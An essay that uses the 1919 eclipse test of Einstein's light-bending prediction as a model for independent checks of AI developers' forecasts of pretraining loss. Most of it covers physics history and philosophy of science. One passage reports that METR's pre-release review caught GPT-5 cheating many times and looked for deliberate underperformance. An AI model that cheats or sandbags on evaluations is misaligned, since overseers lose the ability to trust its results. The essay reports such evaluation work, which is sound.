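# The 1919 eclipse test as a model for independent checks of AI developers' predictions

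## The eclipse test and the forecasts AI developers publish

The 1919 eclipse test measured how far the Sun's gravity bends the light of stars behind it. Albert Einstein had predicted the amount from his general theory of relativity. British astronomers who did not work with him photographed the stars, measured the photographs and published the result. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also publish predictions about models they have not yet built or released, and these predictions have begun to matter in arguments over how fast the companies should develop AI. For one of the most closely watched quantities, the company that makes the prediction also makes the measurement. How much of the astronomers' checking could outsiders repeat for an AI developer's prediction?

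### From a figure in 1911 to an announcement in 1919

Einstein calculated in 1911 that light grazing the Sun's edge would bend by 0.87 arcseconds. In 1915 he completed general relativity, in which the Sun's mass also curves the space around it, and the predicted bending doubled to 1.75 arcseconds. The smaller value is called the half-deflection and the larger the full deflection.

An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. A coin 24 millimetres across, about the size of a one-euro piece, covers one arcsecond at a distance of five kilometres and 1.75 arcseconds at a little under three. The full deflection, 1.75 arcseconds for a star exactly at the Sun's limb, is less than a thousandth of the Sun's apparent width of roughly 1,900 arcseconds. At twice the distance from the Sun's centre, the shift is half as large.

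Nobody in 1919 could photograph stars near the Sun on an ordinary day because, as Einstein explained in *Special and General Relativity*, sunlight makes the atmosphere so bright that those stars are invisible. In a total eclipse, the Moon covers the Sun's disc, the sky darkens for a few minutes, and the stars around the Sun show up on a photographic plate, a sheet of coated glass. The astronomers also need a photograph of the same stars at night, taken weeks or months earlier or later, when the Sun is in another part of the sky. If the Sun bends light, the stars on the eclipse plate sit slightly farther from the Sun's position than they do on the night plate.

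The eclipse of 29 May 1919 crossed Brazil, the Atlantic and central Africa. Two British parties left Liverpool together on 8 March to observe it (Crispino and Kennefick, 2019, *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*). Arthur Stanley Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, and Edwin Cottingham, a clockmaker, went to Principe, an island off West Africa. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, went to Sobral in north-eastern Brazil. Cloud hid the Sun at both places when the eclipse began. The sky around the Sun cleared moments before totality at Sobral, but on Principe the cloud thinned only towards the end. Crommelin and Davidson took their night photographs at Sobral in July and reached England in late August. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the analysis of their plates at Greenwich.

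On 6 November 1919, at a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the Royal Astronomical Society in London, the astronomers announced that the photographs supported the full deflection. Newspapers around the world reported the news, and Einstein became famous. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) published the complete account a few weeks later as *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*.

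Earman and Glymour (1980), who studied the expeditions and their forerunners, found that British physicists before 1919 were not inclined to accept Einstein's new account of gravitation, or even to take much trouble to understand it. They also deny that the test gave a clean result, and Coles (2001), in *Einstein, Eddington and the 1919 Eclipse*, adds that the experiment's fame has since hidden the controversy that surrounded it at the time. The test is useful as a model partly because people came to accept its outcome despite bad weather and disputed data.

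### What developers train, and what they measure

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and compute how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which are set automatically during training. Training software runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that this simple process produces the models' intelligence and that most other techniques only harness it.

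Developers call that stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants in this second stage. He wrote the paper as chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

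Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows the calculation on the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token to be predicted, take the natural logarithm of each probability, change the sign and average:

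loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. One that always gave it a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.1 would score 2.30. This quantity is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, scores about 0.99, and a much later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scores about 0.76. In terms of probability, the geometric average per token rises from about 37 to about 47 per cent. The change looks small given how much more the later model can do, which is one reason to interpret the figures carefully.

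A loss figure applies only to a particular text. The model must not have seen that text in training, since it could otherwise score well by recalling it. The figure also depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that different token schemes, training methods and data sets give different scores, which makes models from different companies hard to compare. A developer who quotes a loss therefore has to state more conditions than an astronomer who quotes a deflection, which depends on the star's distance from the Sun.

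A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, comes closer than loss to measuring what most people want to know. The score might be the share of a set of mathematics problems that a model solves. Once models solve nearly all of them, the score no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But loss doesn't measure what the second stage of training adds. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore forecast loss correctly and benchmark scores incorrectly, or the reverse.

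### Forecasts, and the people who might check them

Developers routinely make forecasts. A large training run is expensive, so they train small models first, fit a scaling law (a formula that relates loss to computing power, model size or data), and use it to plan the large run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies keep most of this work internal.

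They also publish broader, less precise expectations. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, as Lorica reports. The same post, which overfeed.news quotes, links a range of future loss values to "further transformative capabilities". The range is numerical, but it is not obvious what observation would count against the description of the capabilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His social media remark is not a survey of past forecasts, but it identifies a weakness in them, which is that a developer may be able to predict next year's loss and still have little idea what a model with that loss will do.

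These statements matter for safety as well as investment. OpenAI published its loss figures as part of a safety proposal. In Kaplan's summary, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Under this scheme, measurements that a company made with its own tools would help decide whether it could proceed.

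Outside evaluators, organisations that test or review a developer's models but are not part of the developer, are the obvious candidates to take a second reading. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, chiefly to judge whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two parts of that work. An automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of the model cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and its answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading, so the assurance depended partly on what OpenAI told METR, even though METR did its own testing.

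Outsiders can check less when the measure is loss. OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models in November 2026, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR within two days in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their calculation was independent, but it relied on OpenAI's own measurements, made on text from OpenAI's own code. In the 1919 test, British astronomers rather than Einstein photographed the eclipse and measured the star positions.

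Companies have a competitive reason to withhold even this much. Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but the post presents the urgency of shared safety measures as outweighing that disadvantage. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share such data, and released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Einstein did not face this problem, because his theory lost nothing when other people read it.

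### The five features to compare

When an AI developer predicts something about its own models, outsiders can reproduce some parts of the 1919 test, but commercial secrecy prevents them from reproducing others. Five features of the test are worth considering separately.

1. *A number derived from stated reasoning.* Einstein set out the steps from his theory to 1.75 arcseconds. Other physicists could follow them, look for a mistake, and see which assumption would have to go if the number turned out wrong.

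2. *A public record of the number before the measurement.* The full deflection was in print well before May 1919, so nobody could adjust it afterwards to suit the photographs.

3. *Rival values that differ measurably.* *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* opens with three alternatives that the expeditions hoped to tell apart: no bending, the half-deflection and the full deflection. The last two differ by 0.88 arcseconds, about five times the uncertainty of the best telescope at Sobral. Had they differed by a tenth of that, the same photographs would have decided nothing between them.

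4. *Measurers outside the predictor's control.* Einstein did not choose the telescopes, handle the plates or decide when to publish. This is a weaker condition than neutrality. Eddington was well disposed to the theory; Dyson, who took the most disputed decision about the data, did not share that bias, according to Crispino and Kennefick.

5. *Published data.* The astronomers printed a reproduction of one of the Sobral negatives and undertook, as far as possible, to supply photographic prints to astronomers who wanted to judge the quality for themselves, in a passage that the photography site Luminous-Lint quotes. The plates survived as well, and a Greenwich team measured the Sobral ones again in the late 1970s.

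This list of five features is a tool for analysis. The astronomers of 1919 did not work from it, and good evidence can lack one or more of the features. For example, general relativity had already explained an anomaly in Mercury's motion, but Einstein could not have predicted the anomaly in advance because astronomers had measured it decades earlier. Yet by Earman and Glymour's account, this explanation was what obliged British physicists to take notice of the theory at all. It is useful to separate the features because an AI developer can supply some and withhold others. It can publish a forecast but keep the derivation private, or let an evaluator into its offices but require that the data stay there.

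## How Einstein's figure was wrong, corrected and fixed before the eclipse

The half-deflection includes the effect of the Sun's gravity on time, and the full deflection adds its effect on space. A reader who knows some calculus can follow Einstein's reasoning for both.

### The half-deflection

In 1911 Einstein did not yet have a complete theory of gravity, but he had the equivalence principle, which says that nobody inside a small closed room can tell whether the room is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. If the room accelerates upwards, a ray of light entering through one wall will hit the opposite wall slightly lower down, because the room picks up speed while the light is crossing. The principle implies that light must also curve downwards in a room that stands still on the ground.

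To get an amount for the Sun, Einstein (1911), in *Propagation of Light*, reasoned from clocks, which run slower where the gravitational potential is lower. At a distance r from the Sun's centre the potential is −GM/r, where G is Newton's gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. If c is the speed of light far from the Sun, and a single standard of time applies to the whole region, light near the Sun travels more slowly:

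speed at r = c × (1 − GM/(c²r))

The side of a light wave nearer the Sun therefore lags behind the far side, and the wave swings towards the Sun, much as a row of marchers wheels when the people at one end shorten their steps. The angle it turns through in each metre is the fractional change in speed from one metre to the next across the wave. Take a ray that passes the Sun's centre at a closest distance R, and let x be the distance along the ray from that closest point. The turning per metre is then

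GMR / (c²(x² + R²)^(3/2))

The ray bends so little that one can add up these small turns as if the path were straight. The integral of 1/(x² + R²)^(3/2) along the whole line is 2/R², so the total is

half-deflection = 2GM/(c²R)

For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.477 kilometres. For a ray that grazes the Sun's edge, R is the Sun's radius, about 696,000 kilometres. Dividing the first length by the second and doubling the result gives 4.24 × 10⁻⁶ radians. A radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so the angle is about 0.875 arcseconds, which the astronomers of 1919 wrote as 0.87.

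Einstein printed 0.83 arcseconds. Earman and Glymour attribute the difference to the values he used for the constants. Rounding would also explain it, since the paper gives the angle as 4 × 10⁻⁶ radians, which converts to 0.825 arcseconds. Einstein asked astronomers to look for the effect during eclipses, though he admitted that his argument might seem poorly supported or even adventurous.

The same formula follows from much older physics, in which light is a stream of particles that move at speed c and fall towards the Sun like any other body. Over its whole flight past the Sun, a particle gains a sideways speed of 2GM/(cR). Dividing this by its forward speed, c, again gives an angle of 2GM/(c²R). Henry Cavendish did this calculation in about 1784, as Will (2014) recounts in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*. Johann Georg von Soldner, a German astronomer, did it independently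 in an 1801 essay and got 0.84 arcseconds. Jaki (1978), in *Johann Georg von Soldner and the Gravitational Bending of Light*, translated the essay, which had been hard to find even in German.

The editors' notes to *Propagation of Light* in Einstein's collected papers leave open whether Einstein knew of Soldner. He did know that a particle theory of light gave the same result as his, and in a letter of August 1913 he treated this as obvious. Because a particle theory gives that result, Eddington could call the half-deflection Newtonian, although Newton's theory does not require it. Earman and Glymour point out that a follower of Newton must first make an assumption about how gravity affects light, and could equally well assume that it has no effect.

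### The missing half

In general relativity, mass changes distances as well as times. Imagine a flat map of the region around the Sun. In a convenient choice of coordinates, each real distance near the Sun is longer than its length on the map by a factor of 1 + GM/(c²r). Light has farther to go than the map shows, so it appears to cross the map more slowly still:

speed on the map = c × (1 − GM/(c²r)) / (1 + GM/(c²r)) ≈ c × (1 − 2GM/(c²r))

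The slowing is now twice as large at every point. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and so the answer doubles:

full deflection = 4GM/(c²R) = 8.49 × 10⁻⁶ radians = 1.75 arcseconds

Einstein used slightly different coordinates, in which light's apparent speed also depends on its direction, but the total deflection is the same. He gave it as 1.7 arcseconds.

Earman and Glymour object to this style of argument. The slower speed comes from the coordinates used to map space and time, and a physicist who measured the speed of light on the spot, anywhere near the Sun, would always find c. The method gives the right angle because the map becomes accurate far from the Sun, where the ray begins and ends. Eddington explained the difficulty in a 1918 report but still derived the deflection the same way. A modern derivation traces the path of light through curved space and time directly.

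Will regards Einstein's 1911 derivation as correct as it stood, because it gives exactly what the equivalence principle gives when space is flat. But Einstein had presented the result, 0.83 arcseconds, as the deflection astronomers should see, and that prediction was half the right size. Checking the algebra would not have exposed the error, because it lay in the assumption that space is flat, which Einstein had not yet learned to question.

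Physicists now write the deflection in a form that covers many theories of gravity at once:

deflection at the limb = ½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds

The number γ (gamma) measures how much a given mass curves space. If γ = 0, space is flat and the formula gives the half-deflection. General relativity requires γ = 1. Will notes that rival theories predict the same Newtonian part of the deflection but may differ on the part due to the curvature of space. Radio measurements published in 2009 put γ within a few ten-thousandths of 1, confirming the correction far more precisely than anyone could have in 1919.

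### What Einstein could not have adjusted

Einstein announced the new value on 18 November 1915, in the same paper as his calculation of Mercury's orbit. *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) says he published the completed field equations, which relate gravity to matter, on 25 November. *Gravitation bending of light*, a set of lecture slides from Michigan State University, adds that the theory of 18 November was correct for empty space but wrong for the inside of a star. Starlight reaching Earth passes outside the Sun, so the revision a week later did not change the value.

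Einstein could not have doubled his figure to match observations, because he had no measurement of the deflection. Rain had spoiled one attempt to measure it in 1912, and war and cloud had ended those of 1914. Astronomers had a few older eclipse photographs, taken for other purposes, but nobody had obtained a usable measurement from them.

Einstein's theory also had no free parameters, which are quantities that have to be set by looking at data. The formula for the full deflection contains G, M, c and R, which other measurements had already settled, and a factor of 4, which comes from the field equations. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody stress that Einstein repeatedly pointed out that he could not change the predictions, so the tests would either support the theory or refute it. If the theory had allowed γ to take any value, its supporters could have matched an observed deflection of 1.2 arcseconds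 by setting γ to 0.37, or one of 1.75 by setting it to 1, and neither match would have been much evidence for the theory.

Einstein did have some relevant data, from Mercury. The long axis of its orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein knew the size of the discrepancy when he was working. His equations gave 43 arcseconds per century, and observations at the time gave 45, plus or minus 5. Dyson and his colleagues explained the link to starlight in the eclipse report. The departure from Newton's law that shifts Mercury's orbit grows with speed, they wrote, and at the speed of light it doubles the curvature of the path. The full deflection was therefore not wholly independent of what astronomers already knew, but Einstein did not adjust a quantity to fit Mercury and then apply it to light.

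### How far others had checked the calculation

In January 1916 the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of the field equations for the space around a single round mass. It showed that the approximation Einstein had used was accurate and, as Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody emphasise, that no other solution was possible. Johannes Droste, in the Netherlands, found the same solution independently.

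Schwarzschild and Droste both used their solution to recalculate Mercury's orbit, but Earman and Glymour record that neither attempted the deflection of light, so their work was not quite a check of the 1.75 arcseconds. The Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter did calculate the deflection, in the papers that brought general relativity to Britain, but he repeated Einstein's derivation with few changes. Eddington's 1918 version followed it as well. By the time the expeditions left Liverpool, other people had confirmed the geometry by a separate route, but they had mostly repeated the last step, from the geometry to the angle, without testing it, so a flaw there could have gone unnoticed.

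Most of the astronomers who tried to measure the deflection could not have found such a flaw. Clarence Chant of Toronto led a Canadian expedition to measure it in 1922. In April 1923 he told a colleague that people asked him almost daily to explain Einstein and that he had to "plead ignorance" of how the results came about. He had just heard that the physicist Joseph Larmor thought Einstein's value was twice the correct one, and he did not know whom to believe. Only a handful of outsiders had the training to check the published derivation, and the rest had to trust those few or wait for the photographs.

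### Why the order of events might matter

Einstein's figure was on record three and a half years before the eclipse. Most people find its agreement with the measurements more impressive than if he had produced it afterwards, but philosophers have disagreed for almost two centuries about whether they are right.

Karl Popper did more than anyone to make the eclipse the standard example. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, relates that Popper was working with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theories when the result arrived, and was struck by the contrast. He thought Adler's theories could explain any behaviour, whereas Einstein's ruled out things that astronomers might well have seen. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, quotes Popper stressing that these included "results which everybody before Einstein would have expected". Popper called such a prediction risky.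 He thought scientists could keep a theory for the time being if its risky prediction held up, but he did not think this made the theory probable.

How risky a theory is depends on what it excludes, and not obviously on when its predictions were made. John Stuart Mill had made a similar point against William Whewell in the nineteenth century, arguing that fulfilled predictions mainly impress the uninformed. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes offered a reason why predictions still seem to count for more than explanations of known data. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds, rather than the timing, make the hypothesis more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes this argument and its successors.

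Keynes's explanation only partly fits 1919, because the half-deflection also had independent grounds. According to the eclipse report, physicists had reasons apart from the equivalence principle to expect light to have weight, especially once experiments had shown that gravity acts on the energy stored in uranium. The full deflection had the additional support of the success with Mercury.

John Worrall, a philosopher of science in London, asked what went into building a theory rather than when the facts became known. On his view, a fact is a good test of a theory if nobody needed it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Philosophers call this property use-novelty. Worrall's usual example is the wave theory of light. The theory does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so a physicist measures its pattern of bright and dark fringes and works out the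 wavelength from that. The fringes then necessarily agree with the completed theory. They support the chosen wavelength, provided that one already has reason to believe in waves. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern in a different experiment, that success supports the wave theory itself.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers proposed that the gravity of an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was causing the unexplained rotation of Mercury's orbit. They could choose Vulcan's mass and distance to produce the observed amount of rotation, so matching that amount was not evidence that Vulcan existed. They needed to see the planet, and although several people reported sightings, none was confirmed. Einstein got the same amount without choosing any values to fit it. By Worrall's standard, Mercury's orbit and the eclipse were both fair tests of general relativity, and it doesn't matter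 that one observation came before the theory and the other after it. A scaling law is like the sodium light example because developers fit its constants to earlier training runs, so only runs they left out of the fit can count as evidence for it.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a statistical reason for distrusting a close fit. All measurements contain noise. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point on a graph, noise included, and will then do badly on the next set of points. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober use a score due to Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

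score = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood (a measure of how closely the model fits) by more than 1. General relativity has k = 0 for the deflection of light.

Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. They conclude that if outsiders can inspect both theories and calculate both scores, it makes no difference who predicted and who fitted, because the scores already include any evidence that history could provide. But if outsiders don't know what the theories are, or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a useful sign that she has not overfitted.

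Having a prediction in advance matters more when its derivation is secret. Physicists in 1916 could read Einstein's theory and see that it had no free parameters, so for them it was merely convenient that the prediction was dated before the eclipse. When an AI developer keeps its forecasting method private, outsiders can't count the parameters, and a forecast dated before the result is one of the few protections they have.

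Einstein's one success, judged only as a forecasting record and without his derivation, gave modest grounds for confidence. The astronomers had three values in view, so a person who picked one at random would have had a one in three chance of being right. Einstein had also published two figures for this quantity, and one was wrong. His record is far weaker than the one in an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, who asks us to imagine someone who correctly calls 99 coin tosses before they happen. The chance of doing that by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so we conclude that the person has some reliable method, and we trust the call for toss 100. We would not give the same trust to someone who only recited the 99 results afterwards.

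### Mercury or starlight

If evidence carried more weight when it was predicted in advance, we would expect physicists in the 1920s to have valued the eclipse result above the evidence from Mercury's orbit. Stephen Brush reported in 1989 that he had found the reverse in their writings. His explanation, which Mayo accepts, is that astronomers had known about the anomaly in that orbit since 1859, and their many attempts to explain it within Newton's theory had all failed. The bending of starlight was a new finding, so nobody could yet rule out an ordinary cause.

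Physicists looked for other explanations of the result. Alexander Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light. Eddington replied that the temperature would have had to fall much further than it did. H. F. Newall proposed that the corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, had acted as a lens. Frederick Lindemann answered that a corona dense enough to do this would shine far more brightly than the real one and burn up comets passing through it. Scientists took these explanations seriously even though they came after the result. The explanations failed because each required something that observers would have noticed.

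Oliver Lodge was a physicist who believed in the ether, the medium that many people had supposed light waves to travel through. Before the results, he promised to rescue Newton by modifying the ether if the full deflection appeared, and when it did, he kept his word. His case is a problem for anyone who treats an early date as evidence for a hypothesis, because his was on record before the results, as Einstein's was, and gained no support from that. Lindemann had considered a similar idea and found that it needed one value of a constant to explain the bending of light and another to explain Mercury's orbit.

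According to Brush's later survey, the eclipse result drew enormous public attention and forced all physicists to take general relativity seriously, so it would be going too far to say that the eclipse mattered less. Theoretical physicists also regarded Mercury as strong evidence, though, and the attention a result gets can differ from its weight as evidence. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that scholars have repeatedly studied the key examples without agreeing whether the scientists involved gave special credit to new predictions.

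More than one theory can predict the same result precisely. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity in flat space and time, which he had designed to give the correct bending of light and the correct planetary orbits. Its predictions differed from those of Einstein's theory for a third effect, the reddening of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field, but nobody measured that reliably until the 1960s. Measurements of starlight bending alone could not decide between the two theories. Whitehead already knew the answers when he designed his, which is a reason to credit Einstein's theory more but does not refute Whitehead's.

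### A fixed prediction and an open analysis

The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that a theorist who predicts a result before it is known cannot have adjusted the theory to fit it, but the experimenter knows what result the theory requires and might adjust the analysis to match. Mayo opens her chapter with Weinberg's remark, and her discussion of the eclipse depends on it.

She argues that people value a prediction for the severity of the test it provides. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have failed to agree had it been false. It usually helps if nobody has used the data to construct the hypothesis, but this is not essential. For example, a teacher might add up a class's examination scores, divide by the number of students and announce the average. The teacher has built this claim entirely from the data, so it was certain to fit them.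 Yet it could not have fitted if it had been false, so the data support it as strongly as data can.

In Mayo's account, the eclipse analysis was full of reasoning like the teacher's. The 1.75 arcseconds were fixed, but the astronomers still had to use the eclipse plates to work out how the scale and orientation of each plate had changed. They then had to extrapolate from the stars they could measure, all at least two solar radii from the Sun's centre, to a ray at the Sun's edge. The plates from one of the Sobral telescopes pointed towards the half-deflection, and the astronomers used those same plates to conclude that they were unreliable. A strict ban on using data twice would rule out all of these steps. Mayo defends them on the ground that the methods were well understood and would seldom have led to a wrong answer.

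Hudson (2003), in *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments*, disagreed. He accepts that data not used to build a hypothesis are not always better, but holds that scientists should prefer them unless they have a reason not to. The conclusion that the Sobral telescope was faulty rested on the same data it was used to discard, so Hudson's principle makes it initially suspect. He re-examined the history, found legitimate reasons to doubt that conclusion, and partly restored Earman and Glymour's more critical view. Mayo replied in *Novel work on problems of novelty?* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argued that the plates were suspect whatever else one might say about them, so the physicists were right to discard them.

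Whether the astronomers were right to exclude data depends on the plates. In general, Hudson seems correct that removing unwelcome data needs a defence that other exclusions may not, and Mayo seems correct that such a defence can succeed. Einstein's publication of his number in 1915 does not settle the matter, because it constrained him but not the astronomers' choice of plates. Someone would have had to write down beforehand which plates would count to constrain that choice too, and this was only partly possible because the number of stars they could photograph depended on the weather.

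### If the 1914 expedition had succeeded

In 1914 the Berlin astronomer Freundlich went to Russia to test the half-deflection, which Einstein had published as 0.83 arcseconds, but the outbreak of war stopped him. *The Great Eclipse of 1919*, by aetherczar, quotes a biographer of Einstein who imagines that Freundlich had been able to work and had measured about 1.7 arcseconds. A year later, Einstein would have published a new theory that gave 1.7. The biographer thinks people would have wrongly seen this as an arbitrary adjustment, and the number would no longer have impressed them.

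That seems right as a guess about people, but as a judgement of the evidence it would have been mostly unfair. A repair is ad hoc, in Popper's sense, if it explains the fact that caused the trouble and has no other testable consequence. A standard example is George FitzGerald's proposal, after an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, that moving bodies shrink by just the amount needed to hide it. The theory of 1915, by contrast, also gave Mercury's orbit and the reddening of light, and its figure for starlight could not be changed separately from these. Worrall, Hitchcock and Sober would have had to give the theory the same credit as they do now, because its equations would have been the same.

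Some suspicion would still have been reasonable. Einstein went through more than one version of his theory between 1911 and the end of November 1915. A theorist who already knows that the answer is 1.7 may look hard for the error in a draft that gives 0.83 and stop looking once a draft gives 1.7. Selecting among drafts in this way fits the theory to the data even if the theory has no free parameters. It can happen without any intent to deceive, and it leaves little trace in the published equations. A reader who understood the equations could have discounted most of the worry by asking whether each assumption had independent justification. Chant and astronomers like him would have had only the sequence of events to go by, which would have looked suspicious.

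In a less flattering version of the story, which is at least as likely, the 1914 plates are poor and give a figure near 0.9. Measurements of this effect could easily be wrong by that much. In July 1919 William Campbell of the Lick Observatory in California told the Royal Astronomical Society that photographs of the 1918 eclipse excluded the full deflection and allowed the half-deflection, but later examination showed that the photographs could not support either conclusion. After a similar error in 1914, Einstein would have been withdrawing a figure in 1915 that observers believed they had confirmed. His wrong prediction would have passed the test, even though it was public, numerical and risky, and was made years in advance with its derivation in print.

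Einstein's 1911 figure did no harm because nobody tested it before he replaced it. Campbell still referred to this smaller value in his report as the one expected on the "original Einstein hypothesis". According to a history from Tel Aviv University, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz passed Einstein a provisional result of between 0.9 and 1.8 arcseconds in the autumn of 1919. Einstein took it as support for general relativity and told a journalist, who announced in a Berlin newspaper that the theory was proved. But the low end of that range was also close to Einstein's earlier prediction, which was half the deflection predicted by general relativity. If the final result had been about 0.9, a loyal supporter could have said that Einstein had predicted that too.

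In 1918, before he sailed, Eddington wrote out what each possible outcome would mean, and stated that a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds "would overthrow Einstein's theory". Recording a prediction prevents its author from choosing another number later only if it is clear which number stands and what result would count as failure. The same holds for anyone who makes many forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared a large number of childhood experiences with later behaviour and found several strong correlations, as it was bound to do by chance alone. If a company makes fifty private forecasts and later publishes only the one that came true, that success may be worth very little as evidence, even if the date on the document is genuine.

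## Who set out to test the prediction, and how independent they were

Astronomers from Argentina, Germany and the United States had tried to measure the deflection before the British did, but the only team that brought home measurable plates never published its result. The four groups differed in how closely they were tied to Einstein.

### Einstein's ally in Berlin

Erwin Freundlich, a junior assistant at the Berlin Observatory who had trained as a mathematician, heard that Einstein was disappointed by astronomers' lack of interest in his prediction and offered to help test it. He read Einstein's 1911 paper in proof and spent the next few years looking for evidence for or against the prediction.

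Freundlich began with existing photographs of several eclipses, which the Lick Observatory had taken while searching for Vulcan. In October 1911, at the Berlin railway station, he met Charles Perrine, who had taken many of the plates and by then directed the Argentine national observatory at Córdoba. Perrine doubted that the plates would be useful, because they covered little sky, the exposures were short and the Sun was off centre. Crispino and Paolantonio recount in *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020) that Campbell, Lick's director, sent copies anyway, but Freundlich could conclude nothing from them.

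At Freundlich's request, Perrine tried to measure the bending of light at the eclipse of 10 October 1912, and took two cameras with lenses lent by Lick to the Brazilian town of Cristina. Several other expeditions had come to the region, but none of them had that aim. It rained on and off for more than four days, and the astronomers could not observe the eclipse. Eddington and Davidson were also in Brazil that month, to study the Sun's corona. *The October 10, 1912 solar eclipse expeditions and the first attempt* (Crispino, 2020) reproduces a letter in which Eddington tells his mother about a "very jolly" dinner with Perrine's party in Rio de Janeiro. Eddington may have first heard of Einstein's prediction that evening, but nobody knows whether it came up.

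Freundlich planned his own expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of 21 August 1914. The director of his observatory refused to pay for it. Einstein promised to find private money if necessary, and the chemist Emil Fischer and the arms manufacturer Krupp provided the funds. Perrine lent camera parts and took his own team to the same area. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and the Russians interned Freundlich and seized his instruments. He got home in September through a prisoner exchange. Perrine's team took a few photographs through cloud but could not measure any star positions on them. Campbell and his colleague Heber Curtis, who had set up Lick's cameras near Kiev, saw only cloud and had to leave their instruments in Russia.

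Freundlich's attempt depended on Einstein more than any of the other early ones did. Einstein had encouraged him, discussed methods with him by letter and helped to raise the money. Einstein had also told a friend that he no longer doubted his theory, whether the eclipse observation succeeded or not. A favourable result from Freundlich's expedition would therefore have needed independent confirmation.

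Freundlich's loyalty did not last. In 1929 he finally photographed an eclipse successfully, in Sumatra, and got a deflection about 30 per cent larger than general relativity predicts. *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (Rüdiger, 2026) describes how Freundlich and his Potsdam colleagues declared the theory's value incompatible with their observations and attacked the British analysis of 1919, sometimes with Einstein in the room. Einstein chaired the board that oversaw Freundlich's institute, so Freundlich was formally his subordinate. Hans Ludendorff, who directed the Potsdam observatory, analysed the same Sumatra plates and got 1.90 arcseconds, much closer to the prediction. Freundlich's error went against Einstein's theory, although his connections would have led people to expect an error in its favour.

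### The plates that Lick kept back

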